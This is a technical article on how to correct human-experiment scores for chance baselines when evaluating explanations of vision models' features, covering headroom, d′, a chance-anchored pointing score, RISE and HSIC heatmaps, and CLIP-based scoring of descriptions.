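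### Differences and ratios

Let $p$ be the share of correct answers with the explanation and $g$ the share without a useful one. Four corrected scores are:

| Correction | Formula | Score if the explanation adds nothing | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | $p - g$ | 0 | $1 - g$ |
| Ratio | $p / g$ | 1 | $1 / g$ |
| Share of headroom | $(p - g)/(1 - g)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Difference in d′ | $\sqrt{2}\,[z(p) - z(g)]$ | 0 | no limit |

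In the last row, $z(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1.

The simplest correction is to subtract the baseline from the score. On ResNet-50, a score of 83% and a baseline of 60% give a difference of 23 points, or 23 more correct answers in every 100 trials. This describes what the explanation achieved without requiring a theory of how people guess. Treating the difference as the share of trials in which people understood the unit requires an odd assumption, that they understood it exactly where they would otherwise have been wrong. This is because a participant who understands the unit but could also have found the answer by elimination adds nothing to the difference.

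Using the ratio means assuming that an explanation multiplies people's chance of success by the same factor, whatever the baseline. This can't hold in general, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. An explanation can double a baseline score of 50%, but it can multiply a baseline score of 80% by at most 1.25.

### The share of headroom

The third correction divides the gain by the largest possible gain. It is known as Abbott's formula, after a 1925 paper by W. S. Abbott on the effectiveness of insecticides. Some insects in a trial die without any insecticide. If 20% of the untreated insects die and 68% of the treated ones do, the gain is 48 percentage points out of a possible 80, so the insecticide killed 60% of the insects that would otherwise have survived.

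Psychophysicists know the same formula as the correction for guessing. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* derives it from the high-threshold model, in which an observer either perceives a stimulus or perceives nothing and guesses. Applied to the image-choice task, the model means that people understand the unit in a share $u$ of the trials and answer those correctly, and that they do no better than the baseline in the rest:

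$$p = u + (1 - u)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

This assumes that understanding and guessing are independent, so that people are equally likely to understand a unit whether or not elimination would have solved the trial anyway. That may be wrong, because a unit whose weakest images all show corn may also have an unusually tidy set of strongest images. The assumption can't be checked from the two percentages alone. Under independence, ResNet-50's figures mean that people understood 57.5% of the trials. The estimate would be 23% if the trials they understood never overlapped with those they would have got right anyway, and 83% if the overlap were as large as possible.

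*The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of how neighbouring letters make a letter harder to recognise, applies the formula with a similar reservation. It describes the corrected score as meaningful for yes-or-no tasks but not for identification tasks. It still uses the score because the correction removes the effect of how many options people had.

Experimental evidence also counts against the high-threshold model itself. Suppose a listener has to say whether a faint tone was present, and the experimenter uses rewards to make the listener more or less willing to say yes. The model predicts that correct and false reports of a tone will rise together along a straight line, but in experiments they follow a curve. The corrected score therefore changes with the listener's willingness to say yes, even though their hearing has stayed the same. The National Academies report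 that researchers rejected the model as an adequate account of detection for this reason.

This matters less in the image-choice task. A forced choice makes everybody use the same criterion, so willingness to say yes doesn't affect the score. Working out what nine pictures have in common may also be more all-or-nothing than hearing a faint tone, since people often either notice a shared feature such as fish scales or don't. But many participants probably have only a vague idea of the pattern, and the formula doesn't account for partial understanding.

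### Signal detection and d′

*Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of the faintest light that mice can see, contrasts two explanations for a bias towards one answer. In high-threshold theory, the bias comes from random guessing. In signal detection theory, observers always have some evidence, and the bias comes from how much of it they require before they say yes.

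In the image-choice task, each query image gives the participant an impression of how well it fits the unit. The impressions are noisy, and the participant picks the image with the stronger one. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of the two images, in standard deviations of the noise. Because the participant compares two noisy impressions, the noise in the comparison is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as the noise in either. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, the reverse of $z$, then

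$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(p)$$

A score of 50% gives a d′ of 0, and 76% gives a d′ of 1. Vision researchers often use a d′ of 1 as their threshold, as in *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, which measures how finely people judge depth.

A 10-point gain in accuracy raises d′ more when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.36 to d′, while going from 85% to 95% adds 0.86. Subtracting the baseline's d′ assumes that an explanation moves the two impressions apart by the same distance, whatever other cues the participant has. If all 30 people answer correctly for a unit, its d′ is infinite, so researchers can't simply average d′ over units. They can calculate d′ from the model's average accuracy instead, but this treats all its units as equally hard, even though scores vary widely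 within a model.

### ResNet-50 against ViT-B/32

Colin and colleagues compare the published scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32 with each model's baseline, 60.0% and 53.6% respectively, which they measured with uninformative references. They describe ViT-B/32 as 27% above its baseline and ResNet-50 as 23% above. These are differences in percentage points, and the difference for ViT-B/32 is 26.4. The other corrections are not in their paper but can be calculated from the same four numbers. The ranges in brackets show how each result changes across the baseline's published 95% interval.

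| Correction | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 |
| Difference | 23.0 points (21.0–24.9) | 26.4 points (24.1–28.7) | ViT-B/32 |
| Ratio | 1.38 (1.34–1.43) | 1.49 (1.43–1.56) | ViT-B/32 |
| Share of headroom | 57.5% (55.3–59.4) | 56.9% (54.6–58.9) | Nearly level |
| Difference in d′ | 0.99 (0.92–1.06) | 1.06 (0.98–1.14) | ViT-B/32 |

The reversal holds under three of the four corrections but not under headroom, where ResNet-50 is ahead by 0.6 points. This is because people could gain up to 46.4 points on ViT-B/32 but only 40 on ResNet-50, and they achieved nearly the same share of the possible gain on both.

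Headroom and the ratio lead to different conclusions from the same two percentages because the ratio compares correct answers, while headroom compares mistakes. The headroom formula, $(p - g)/(1 - g)$, equals $1 - (1 - p)/(1 - g)$. The explanation cut mistakes from 40% of trials to 17% on ResNet-50, and from 46.4% to 20% on ViT-B/32. In both cases, about 43% of the mistakes remained.

Three corrections against one is not a majority that should decide anything, because the d′ result depends on a further choice. Plain subtraction treats the explanation as adding a fixed distance to the one that the other cues provide. Suppose instead that the explanation and the other cues are independent sources of evidence, and that participants weigh them in the best possible way. Then the squares of the d′ values add up, and the explanation's own contribution is

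$$\sqrt{2\,[z(p)^2 - z(g)^2]}$$

This gives 1.30 for ResNet-50 and 1.18 for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 ranks first again. People may not combine cues this well, but assuming they do is no stranger than the assumption behind subtraction. The same data therefore support either ranking within signal detection theory.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The headroom ranges in the table overlap almost completely. Even if the scores of 83% and 80% were exact, the uncertainty in the baselines would allow anything from ViT-B/32 leading by about 2 points to ResNet-50 leading by about 3.5.

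But the scores are not exact, and the corrected result must include the uncertainty in both. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, criticised entomologists who applied Abbott's formula but kept the variance of the uncorrected result, which makes the corrected result look more reliable than it is. Dividing by the headroom also magnifies errors, so each point of error in ResNet-50's score becomes 2.5 points in its share of headroom.

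A pilot study by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which scores for single units had a standard deviation of about 15 points, gives an idea of the size of these errors. With 84 units per model, a model's average is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, as much as the whole gap between the two models. Carrying this uncertainty through the headroom formula, for the baselines as well, gives a difference between the models of 0.6 points, give or take about 11. Plain subtraction gives ViT-B/32 a lead of 3.4 points, give or take about 5. These estimates are rough, because they take the spread from a pilot on two other networks and treat the four averages as unrelated. Still, they suggest that the reversal could be due to chance, whichever formula is used.

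Rounding alone can change which model comes out ahead. Zimmermann and colleagues say only that all nine models scored about 80%, and they show the individual values in a chart. If the true figures were 82.5% and 80.4%, which round to 83% and 80%, the headroom shares would be 56.3% and 57.8%, with ViT-B/32 ahead.

### Scores and baselines from different people

A further weakness is that the scores and the baselines come from different experiments. The 83% and 80% come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only people from six countries who had completed at least 2,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%. The baselines come from a later experiment with other people. Colin and colleagues do not name the platform for this control experiment, but they recruited for their two main experiments on Prolific. They say they also ran the original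 version of the task, but they compare the baselines with the 2023 scores and report no accuracy from that run.

The pictures may differ as well. The control experiment ranked 50,000 images, while the 2023 study ranked about 25 times as many.

A difference between the two groups of people could change which model has the higher headroom share. If the Mechanical Turk workers would have gained a quarter more from the elimination shortcut than the control participants did, their baselines would have been 62.5% for ResNet-50 and 54.5% for ViT-B/32, and ViT-B/32 would lead with a headroom share of 56.0% to ResNet-50's 54.7%. If they would have gained a quarter less, ResNet-50 would lead with 60.0% to 57.7%. With plain subtraction, ViT-B/32 would lead in both cases, by 5.0 and 1.8 points.

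Researchers can fix this by recruiting all participants from one pool and randomly assigning them to see either real or uninformative references, with the same units and query images in both groups.

### Utility: people with and without explanations

An earlier study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), used a similar design to test a different kind of explanation, heatmaps that show which parts of a photograph influenced a classifier's decision. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. One group saw no heatmaps. Each of the other groups saw heatmaps from one of six methods while learning, but not during the test, so the heatmaps could not reveal the answers.

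Each group had 30 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, and nobody took part in more than one condition. Earlier studies had tested the same people first without explanations and then with them, which mixes the effect of the explanations with the effect of practice.

The study's utility score is the ratio from the first table: accuracy with heatmaps divided by accuracy without them. After $K$ training examples it is

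$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct after training with explanations})}{P(\text{correct after training without explanations})}$$

The area under the curve over the three sessions then gives a single score. On photographs of huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background, people averaged 61.6% without heatmaps and 82.5% with Grad-CAM heatmaps, a utility of 1.34. On photographs of leaves, the best methods reached 1.13. On ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified, no method scored above 1.00.

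Within one set of photographs, every method has the same baseline, so a higher accuracy normally means a higher score under all four corrections. The choice of formula therefore hardly affects which method appears to help people most with a given classifier, which is the question the study was meant to answer.

The choice of correction affects comparisons between sets. People predicted the leaf classifier correctly 75.2% of the time without heatmaps, so even perfect predictions would have given a utility of only 1.33, slightly less than Grad-CAM's 1.34 on the huskies and wolves. As a share of headroom, Grad-CAM's gain on the huskies and wolves is 54%, and the best gain on the leaves is 40%. The heatmaps helped more with the huskies and wolves by both measures, but the gap is much smaller by headroom than by utility (1.34 against 1.13).

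Another group saw a map of the most eye-catching parts of each photograph, made without using the classifier. This group scored slightly lower than the group without heatmaps on two of the three sets, and Colin and colleagues concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none. On the huskies and wolves the gap was 3 points, which could easily be chance with 30 people per group. But even a gap this small would change the score, so researchers have to choose the baseline as well as the formula. With this group as the baseline, Grad-CAM's utility would rise from 1.34 to 1.41.

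More recent work often subtracts a baseline score. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues define explanation utility as the probability that people correctly predict a model's behaviour with an explanation, minus the probability that they do so without one. For debugging, they propose the same subtraction, using the share of errors that people fix. They note that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that other definitions may suit particular settings.

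Subtraction is also used in tests without people. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), controlled user studies, including the one from 2022, are difficult to scale, and researchers have begun to replace the participants with language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one program to imitate a model using explanations and another to do so without them, then subtracts the second program's accuracy from the first's. If the second program is already accurate, the largest possible difference is small, as in studies with people.

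### When the formula decides the ranking

A measured baseline can settle some questions, such as whether the explanation helped at all, whichever correction formula is used. On both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, people scored more than 20 points above the baseline, far more than the uncertainty in the figures.

It can also settle which of two models people understand better, if the model with the higher score has the same baseline or a lower one. All four corrections rise with $p$ and fall as $g$ rises, so they agree in that case. If people had scored 84% on ViT-B/32 instead of 80%, and its baseline had not changed, ViT-B/32 would have beaten ResNet-50 under every formula, though the lead could still have been due to chance. The formulas can disagree only when the model with the higher score also has the higher baseline, as ResNet-50 does.

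The choice of correction should depend on the question. A hospital that wants to know how many more correct predictions its staff will make with an explanation should use the difference. Headroom is the better default for ranking models by how often people understand their units, because its maximum is the same for every model. However, it relies on the assumption that understanding and guessing are independent. The ratio is a poor choice when baselines differ. Whichever correction they use, researchers should publish $p$ and $g$ separately so that others can apply a different one.

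Researchers could also test the assumptions by keeping ResNet-50's explanations unchanged and choosing weak query images that are harder to rule out, so that the baseline falls from 60% to, say, 52%. If understanding has stayed the same, a good correction should give the same result as before. The four formulas would then predict different scores with the explanation: about 72% for the ratio, 75% for the difference, 77% for d′ and 80% for headroom. An experiment with a few thousand answers, spread over enough people and units, could at least distinguish the highest prediction from the lowest.

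## The pointing task and the chance-anchored score

For their main comparison, Colin and colleagues changed the task instead of correcting the forced-choice score. Participants see one new image and click where they think the feature appears, so there is no second image to rule out. A formula then rescales each click into a "localizability score", on which 0.5 should represent chance for every feature and every model.

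### Clicking on the feature

Participants first read that the study is about how an AI trained to recognise images "thinks", and that the visual elements it uses are not necessarily about the main object in the image. In each trial, the synthetic image, the nine photographs and their heatmaps serve as hints about one such element. Below the hints is a query image they haven't seen before, and they click where they think the element is most pronounced. If the element is a dog's eye, the heatmaps will be bright over the eyes in the nine photographs, and a participant who notices this will click on an eye in the query image. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a conference abstract about the experiment, reports 228 participants, about 40 for each model, and 1,677 trials per model.

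The pointing task has no distractor, so participants can't answer by elimination. They can still score points without understanding the feature, though Colin and colleagues argue that the task forces them to rely on genuine understanding. If all nine heatmaps are bright in the middle, a participant can click in the middle of the new image without knowing why. Someone with no idea can guess by clicking on the main object. The pointing task therefore needs a baseline too, which the scoring formula is supposed to supply.

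### How a RISE heatmap is made

To score a click, the experimenters need to know where the feature is in the query image. Nobody has marked it by hand, so they compute a heatmap with the same method they used for the nine photographs. The method is called RISE, and Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced it to show which parts of a picture a classifier relies on. It works by hiding parts of the picture at random:

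1. Divide the picture into a grid of 7 × 7 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, blur the borders between cells and shift the whole grid by a random number of pixels. This gives a mask.
3. Multiply the picture by the mask, so that the cells that are off turn black, and record the network's output for the masked picture.
4. Repeat this with thousands of masks and average them, giving more weight to masks that produced a high output.

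Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. If $I$ is the picture, $M_i$ the $i$-th of $N$ masks and $f$ the output, the heatmap's value at pixel $x$ is

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(x)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of a mask, about one half. In the original method, $f$ is the probability of a category such as "goldfish". To locate a feature, $f$ has to be the feature's activation. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a simpler reading: leaving aside the blurring, a pixel's value is the mean output over all the masks that keep the pixel visible.

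Suppose a feature lies entirely within one of the 49 cells, and its activation is 1 when that cell is visible and 0 when it is black. That cell gets a value of 1 in the heatmap. Every other cell gets about 0.5, because half of the masks that show it also show the important cell. The values of these other cells differ slightly by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.011 for 4,000 masks. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their heatmaps contain background noise, partly because they use only a sample of the possible masks. The noise hardly matters to someone looking at the heatmap, but it can matter when a formula ranks all the pixels.

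Petsiuk and colleagues also tested their heatmaps with a "pointing game", which counts how often the brightest point falls inside a box people have drawn around the object. For ResNet-50, the brightest point fell inside the box 89% of the time on one collection of photographs and 56% on another. A miss can mean that the heatmap is wrong or that the network relied on something outside the box. The localizability task reverses this test by using the heatmap to score the person, so a participant can lose points for a correct click if the heatmap is wrong.

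### From a click to a score

Colin and colleagues smooth the query image's heatmap and read its value at the clicked pixel. They convert this value into a percentile $p$, the share of the heatmap's pixels whose value is no higher. A click on the brightest pixel has $p = 1$, and a click on a pixel of median brightness has $p = 0.5$.

They do not use $p$ itself as the score, because the same percentile can mean different things on different features. If a feature covers half of the image, a click at the 70th percentile is on the feature. If it covers a tenth of the image, the same percentile is background. They therefore calculate the mean value of the heatmap and find its percentile, $m$. The formula gives a click at the mean a score of 0.5 and stretches the two sides separately, so that scores always run from 0 to 1:

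$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{m} & \text{if } p < m \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - m}{1 - m} & \text{if } p \ge m \end{cases}$$

The value of $m$ depends on how focal the feature is, meaning how little of the image it occupies. A few very bright pixels raise the mean, so most pixels lie below it and $m$ is high. For a single round spot whose brightness follows a bell curve, $m$ is about 0.93 if the standard deviation is a twentieth of the image's width, 0.83 if a tenth and 0.65 if a fifth. If a feature is active everywhere except in a small dark patch, $m$ is below 0.5.

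For a diffuse feature with $m = 0.5$, the score equals the percentile. For a focal feature with $m = 0.9$, a click at the 95th percentile is halfway between the mean and the top, so it scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05/0.10 = 0.75$.

| Percentile of the click | Score if m = 0.5 | Score if m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 80th | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 90th | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 95th | 0.95 | 0.75 |
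| 99th | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Small differences in percentile change the score a lot near the top of a focal heatmap. Moving from the 95th to the 97th percentile adds 0.02 to the score on the diffuse feature and 0.10 on the focal one. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the pixels above the mean of the focal heatmap would fill a square 71 pixels wide, and those above its 95th percentile would fill one 50 pixels wide. Someone who recognises the feature but clicks near its edge can therefore lose a quarter of the possible score.

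Noise in the heatmap can also change $m$. In the example with a single important cell, $m$ would be 0.98 without noise, because 48 of the 49 cells lie below the mean of 0.51. With 4,000 masks, about 18% of the background cells would be above the mean by luck, and $m$ would fall to about 0.80. Real masks are blurred and shifted, which makes the actual effect harder to predict, but $m$ depends on how the heatmap was made as well as on the feature.

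### What random clicks earn

Somebody who clicks completely at random is equally likely to land on any pixel, so $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The click lands above the mean with probability $1 - m$. The scores of such clicks are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so they average 0.75. With probability $m$ it lands below the mean, where scores average 0.25. The expected score is therefore

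$$0.75\,(1 - m) + 0.25\,m = 0.75 - 0.5\,m$$

This is 0.50 for the diffuse feature and 0.30 for the focal one. The median is the score of a click at the 50th percentile, which is $0.25/m$ when $m$ is at least 0.5.

| m | Average score of random clicks | Median score | Share scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 10% |

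In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Colin and colleagues wrote that a participant who clicks at random "scores s = 0.5 in expectation", whether the feature is focal or diffuse. This is true only when $m = 0.5$. In the revised version, they dropped the sentence and wrote that a click above the mean activation scores above chance and a click below it scores below chance. The formula guarantees this if "chance" just means a score of 0.5. The formula and the models' scores did not change. The conference abstract also gives the chance level as 50%.

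The original claim may have come from confusing the score of the average heatmap value with the average score. Under random clicks, the average value is the heatmap's mean, and a click at the mean scores 0.5. The average score is different because the formula turns values into percentiles and stretches the two sides of the mean by different amounts.

Random clicks average a raw percentile of $p = 0.5$ on every heatmap. The anchored score was meant to improve on the raw percentile, but its chance level varies between features because the probability of hitting the region with above-average activation by luck varies. What the anchored score does hold constant is the average for someone who knows which region that is and clicks at random inside it, which is 0.75 on every feature.

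If people guess uniformly, the anchored score therefore understates how well they understand focal features compared with diffuse ones. Suppose people know the region in 70% of trials and click at random inside it, and click anywhere in the image in the other 30%. Their median score, the statistic Colin and colleagues report for their models, is 0.71 for a diffuse feature with $m = 0.5$ and 0.66 for a more focal one with $m = 0.9$, although they understood both equally often. This bias works against Colin and colleagues' finding that models with more local features score higher, so correcting for it alone would probably strengthen that relationship.

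If uniform guessing were the right baseline, scores could be corrected by using the share of headroom, $(s - b)/(1 - b)$, where $b = 0.75 - 0.5m$ is the expected score of a random click on a given heatmap. On every feature, random clicks would then average 0 and a perfect click would score 1. A click at the 95th percentile would score 0.90 on the diffuse feature and 0.64 on the focal one.

### Where people click when they are guessing

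People do not guess uniformly, however. A participant who doesn't understand the hints is more likely to click on the centre of the image or its main object than on a corner of the sky. The instructions warn that the element may not be part of the main object, but someone without a better idea may still click there.

Suppose the main object fills 30% of the image, and people who are guessing click at random somewhere on it. If the focal feature's above-average region (10% of the image) lies entirely on the object, a third of the guesses land in that region. If misses still average 0.25, guesses average about 0.42 on this feature instead of 0.30. If the diffuse feature's above-average region covers the whole object, every guess hits, and the average is about 0.75 instead of 0.50. If the features are active only in the background, every guess misses, and the average falls to about 0.25 on both.

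A guess can thus score from 0.25 to 0.75 on the diffuse feature, depending on where the feature is. As with the partly covered photographs, the baseline will be higher for a model with many features on main objects. Colin and colleagues chose features important to the model's classification of an image, so many of them probably lie on the main object. If so, guesses score higher than uniform clicks would, but we can't tell by how much, or for which models the difference is largest.

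An experiment could measure the chance level by asking people to click without an explanation, or with the explanation of a different feature. Colin and colleagues ran a similar control for the forced-choice task but report none for pointing, so the formula's 0.5 is an assumed chance level, like the nominal 50% in the earlier comparison of nine models.

### How eye-movement researchers deal with the centre

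Researchers who study eye movements have a similar problem when they test programs that predict where people will look in a picture, because people tend to look near the middle whatever the picture shows. *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display* calls this centre bias perhaps the best-established phenomenon in the field. One reason for it is that photographers usually put their subject near the middle. But *Behavioral biases when viewing multiplexed scenes* recounts that people still favoured the centre when Tatler examined images whose content lay to one side, so this cannot be the whole explanation. A click is more deliberate than a glance, so the size of the bias may differ in a pointing task, but there is little reason to expect no bias at all.

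Centre bias can make a poor program look good. A program that predicts the centre for every picture can outperform more complex ones that do not account for the bias, according to *Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search*. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) points out that researchers can raise a program's score on some common measures just by darkening the edges of its maps.

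One of these measures is the area under the curve, or AUC. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes it as performance on a forced choice, in which the program is given two places in the picture and has to pick the one where somebody looked. In one version, the other place is a random pixel. The percentile $p$ of a click is the probability that the heatmap is at least as bright at the clicked place as at a random pixel. Averaged over many clicks, $p$ is an AUC with random pixels as the comparison, so centre bias affects it in the same way.

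Shuffled AUC replaces the random pixels in the comparison with places where people looked in other pictures. These places are just as central on average, so a map that only favours the centre scores about 0.5. For the pointing task, this would mean comparing each click with clicks from other trials. Suppose a participant clicks near the middle of an image, at the 90th percentile of the heatmap. If 100 clicks from other images are placed on this heatmap and 65 of them land on lower values, the shuffled percentile is 0.65, and most of the click's apparent advantage over chance would have come from clicking where people usually click.

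Another measure, normalized scanpath saliency, keeps the heatmap's values instead of ranking them. It subtracts the map's mean from the value at each chosen place and divides by the map's standard deviation:

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Random clicks average exactly 0 on every heatmap, because their average value is the mean $\mu$. The first version of the paper claimed this property for the anchored score. However, the highest possible score varies. A perfect click scores 1 if the feature is fully active on half of the image and absent elsewhere, and 3 if it is fully active on only a tenth and absent elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to choose between a common chance level and a common maximum, unless they apply a further correction.

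Normalized scanpath saliency does not remove centre bias either. *A Locally Weighted Fixation Density-Based Metric* (2017) shows that it tends to reward maps that are bright in the middle, but adds that researchers can shuffle it too. Shuffled AUC and the click percentile both use only the order of the map's values, not their size, a limitation that *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) notes for the AUC measures. On a focal heatmap, most of the ranking may therefore consist of tiny differences in the background.

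Eye-movement researchers disagree about whether to correct for centre bias. *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction* (2021) leaves out shuffled AUC because it penalises programs that correctly predict people's preference for the centre. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend normalized scanpath saliency for benchmarks in which programs are supposed to capture such habits. These objections are weaker for the pointing task, because the researchers don't want to measure a habit of clicking in the middle. Even there, though, shuffling gives participants less credit for correctly clicking on a feature in the middle of an image.

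### Rescoring existing clicks

Researchers could estimate a baseline from the clicks that Colin and colleagues already collected, for example by scoring each heatmap with clicks from other images, as in shuffled AUC. This would account for the habit of clicking in the middle, but not for clicks on the main object, which is in a different place in each image.

To account for both, the researchers could keep the image and the click but change the feature. Suppose a participant saw the explanation for a dog's eye and clicked on the dog's head. The researchers would score this click on the heatmap for the eye, and then on heatmaps for other features of the same model in the same image. If the click scores 0.80 for the eye and averages 0.75 for the others, most of the score came from clicking where many features are active. If the others average 0.45, the participant probably learned something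 specific from the explanation. The researchers could then average the difference between the eye score and the others' average over each model's trials, doing the same for whichever feature each trial explained, and compare the models.

The design may also allow a comparison closer to an experiment. According to the conference abstract, the researchers sampled one image from each of a set of broad categories and kept the three features that mattered most for the model's prediction. If participants clicked on these same images, each image has clicks from people who saw explanations of three different features. The researchers could use the eye's heatmap to compare clicks from people who saw the explanation for the eye with clicks from people who saw the explanation for, say, fur. Everyone would be looking at the same image, with the same centre and main object, so only the explanation would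 differ.

This baseline would be too strict when the features overlap. If the three most important features of a dog image all lie on the dog's face, someone who understands one of them will also score well on the other two. The difference would then measure whether people can tell the features apart, which is harder than knowing roughly where one of them is. Choosing features whose heatmaps barely overlap would help, but would exclude some images.

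Any such rescoring needs the position of every click as well as the heatmaps. According to the May 2026 version, the data and code were not yet public and would be released once the paper was accepted.

### Scoring the same clicks with HSIC

Colin and colleagues also rescored the clicks for the same feature but with a different heatmap method. They used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence that Novello, Fel and Vigouroux turned into a method for explaining image classifiers (*Making Sense of Dependence*, 2022).

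HSIC also starts by hiding random cells of a 7 × 7 grid. For each cell, it then compares the masks in pairs. If two masks that both show or both hide the cell tend to produce similar outputs, the output depends on the cell. The stronger the dependence, the brighter the cell in the heatmap. A cell that has no effect on the output gets a value near zero, whereas RISE gives it roughly the average output. But HSIC does not distinguish between raising and lowering the output, so a cell that suppresses the feature can look as important as one that contains it.

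For the first check, Colin and colleagues scored the brightest point of each HSIC heatmap on the RISE heatmap, as if a participant had clicked there. The median scores ranged from 0.889 to 0.949 across the six models, so the two methods mostly agree about where a feature is strongest. Some agreement is expected because both methods black out patches of the picture. If black patches disturb a network, both heatmaps may be wrong in the same places.

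The agreement differed significantly between models, but Colin and colleagues call the effect negligible because the choice of model explained only about 1% of the variation in ranks ($\epsilon^2 = 0.012$). However, the differences they set out to measure, those between models in people's own clicks, are about as small. The test statistic for those differences was 118.4, slightly lower than the 123.2 for the disagreement between heatmaps, and with 9,000 to 10,000 clicks it also corresponds to about 1% of the variation. A disagreement between heatmap methods could therefore be large enough to affect the ranking of the models.

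The second check scored the participants' original clicks on HSIC heatmaps. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models trained to name labelled categories, and the other four are foundation models trained for general use.

| Model | Score with RISE | Rank | Score with HSIC | Rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 1 | 0.738 | 1 | −0.122 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 2 | 0.692 | 4 | −0.111 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 3 | 0.722 | 3 | −0.075 |
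| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 4 | 0.724 | 2 | −0.072 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 5 | 0.578 | 6 | −0.136 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 6 | 0.649 | 5 | −0.061 |

Every score fell. One likely reason is that participants had learned about the features from RISE heatmaps, so their clicks should match RISE better than any other method. The scoring formula may also have contributed. Novello and colleagues describe RISE heatmaps as much more spread out than HSIC's, and a sharper heatmap usually has a higher $m$. If $m$ rose from 0.70 to 0.85, for example, the average score for uniformly random clicks would fall by 0.075 with no change in understanding.

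The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.714 (p = .111). With only six models, even a fairly strong correlation may not reach significance, so the p-value is weak evidence either way. Colin and colleagues conclude that the broad ordering holds and that the main pattern is not specific to RISE. ViT-B stays first, and SigLIP and DINOv2 stay in the last two places.

But ViT-S drops from second to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP, so the two supervised models no longer both score above all the foundation models. The revised paper's narrower claim, that foundation models score below a supervised model of the same size, still holds, because ViT-B is the same size as they are and still scores higher. But its lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4. If individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two medians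 of about 1,500 clicks each is uncertain by roughly ±2 points, even before accounting for people who clicked more than once. With HSIC as the reference, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 could therefore easily be due to chance.

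## Scoring written descriptions of a feature

In their second task, Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe the feature in words. Participants saw the same synthetic image, photographs and heatmaps as in the pointing task, wrote one short sentence about what the visual element was, and rated their confidence in that description from 1 to 5.

The researchers score descriptions on plausibility and agreement because nobody knows the correct description of a feature. Plausibility measures how well a description fits the images that activate the feature most, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The first version of the paper used only plausibility, then called "nameability".

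The experiment produced 4,470 usable descriptions of about 300 features per model. Across the two experiments, 377 participants passed the checks, and 228 of them did the pointing task. If nobody took part in both, the other 149 wrote the descriptions, 30 each.

### Plausibility, step by step

Plausibility relies on CLIP, whose image encoder and text encoder give similar vectors to a picture and its own caption. To score a description, Colin and colleagues:

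1. take the nine photographs that activate the feature most strongly;
2. cut a square of 96 × 96 pixels, about a fifth of the image, around the brightest point of each photograph's heatmap;
3. turn each crop into a vector with the image encoder, and the description into a vector with the text encoder;
4. calculate the cosine similarity between the description and each crop, and average the nine values.

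Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If $t$ is the description's vector and $c_1, \dots, c_9$ are those of the crops, all scaled to length one, then

$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} t \cdot c_i = t \cdot \bar{c}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average of the nine crop vectors.

The crops are meant to reward people for describing the feature rather than the whole object. In one example from the paper, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 on the full images. On the crops, "stingray" scores 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scores 0.29.

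The second form of the formula shows that plausibility also depends on how alike the crops are. The more they differ, the shorter their average $\bar{c}$ becomes, which lowers the score of every description. Suppose the crops of one feature have an average similarity to each other of 0.9, and those of another feature 0.7. If a description scores 0.27 on the first feature, one at the same angle to $\bar{c}$ scores 0.24 on the second. This drop occurs even if the participant has found the best possible description, though features with varied pictures may well be harder to understand.

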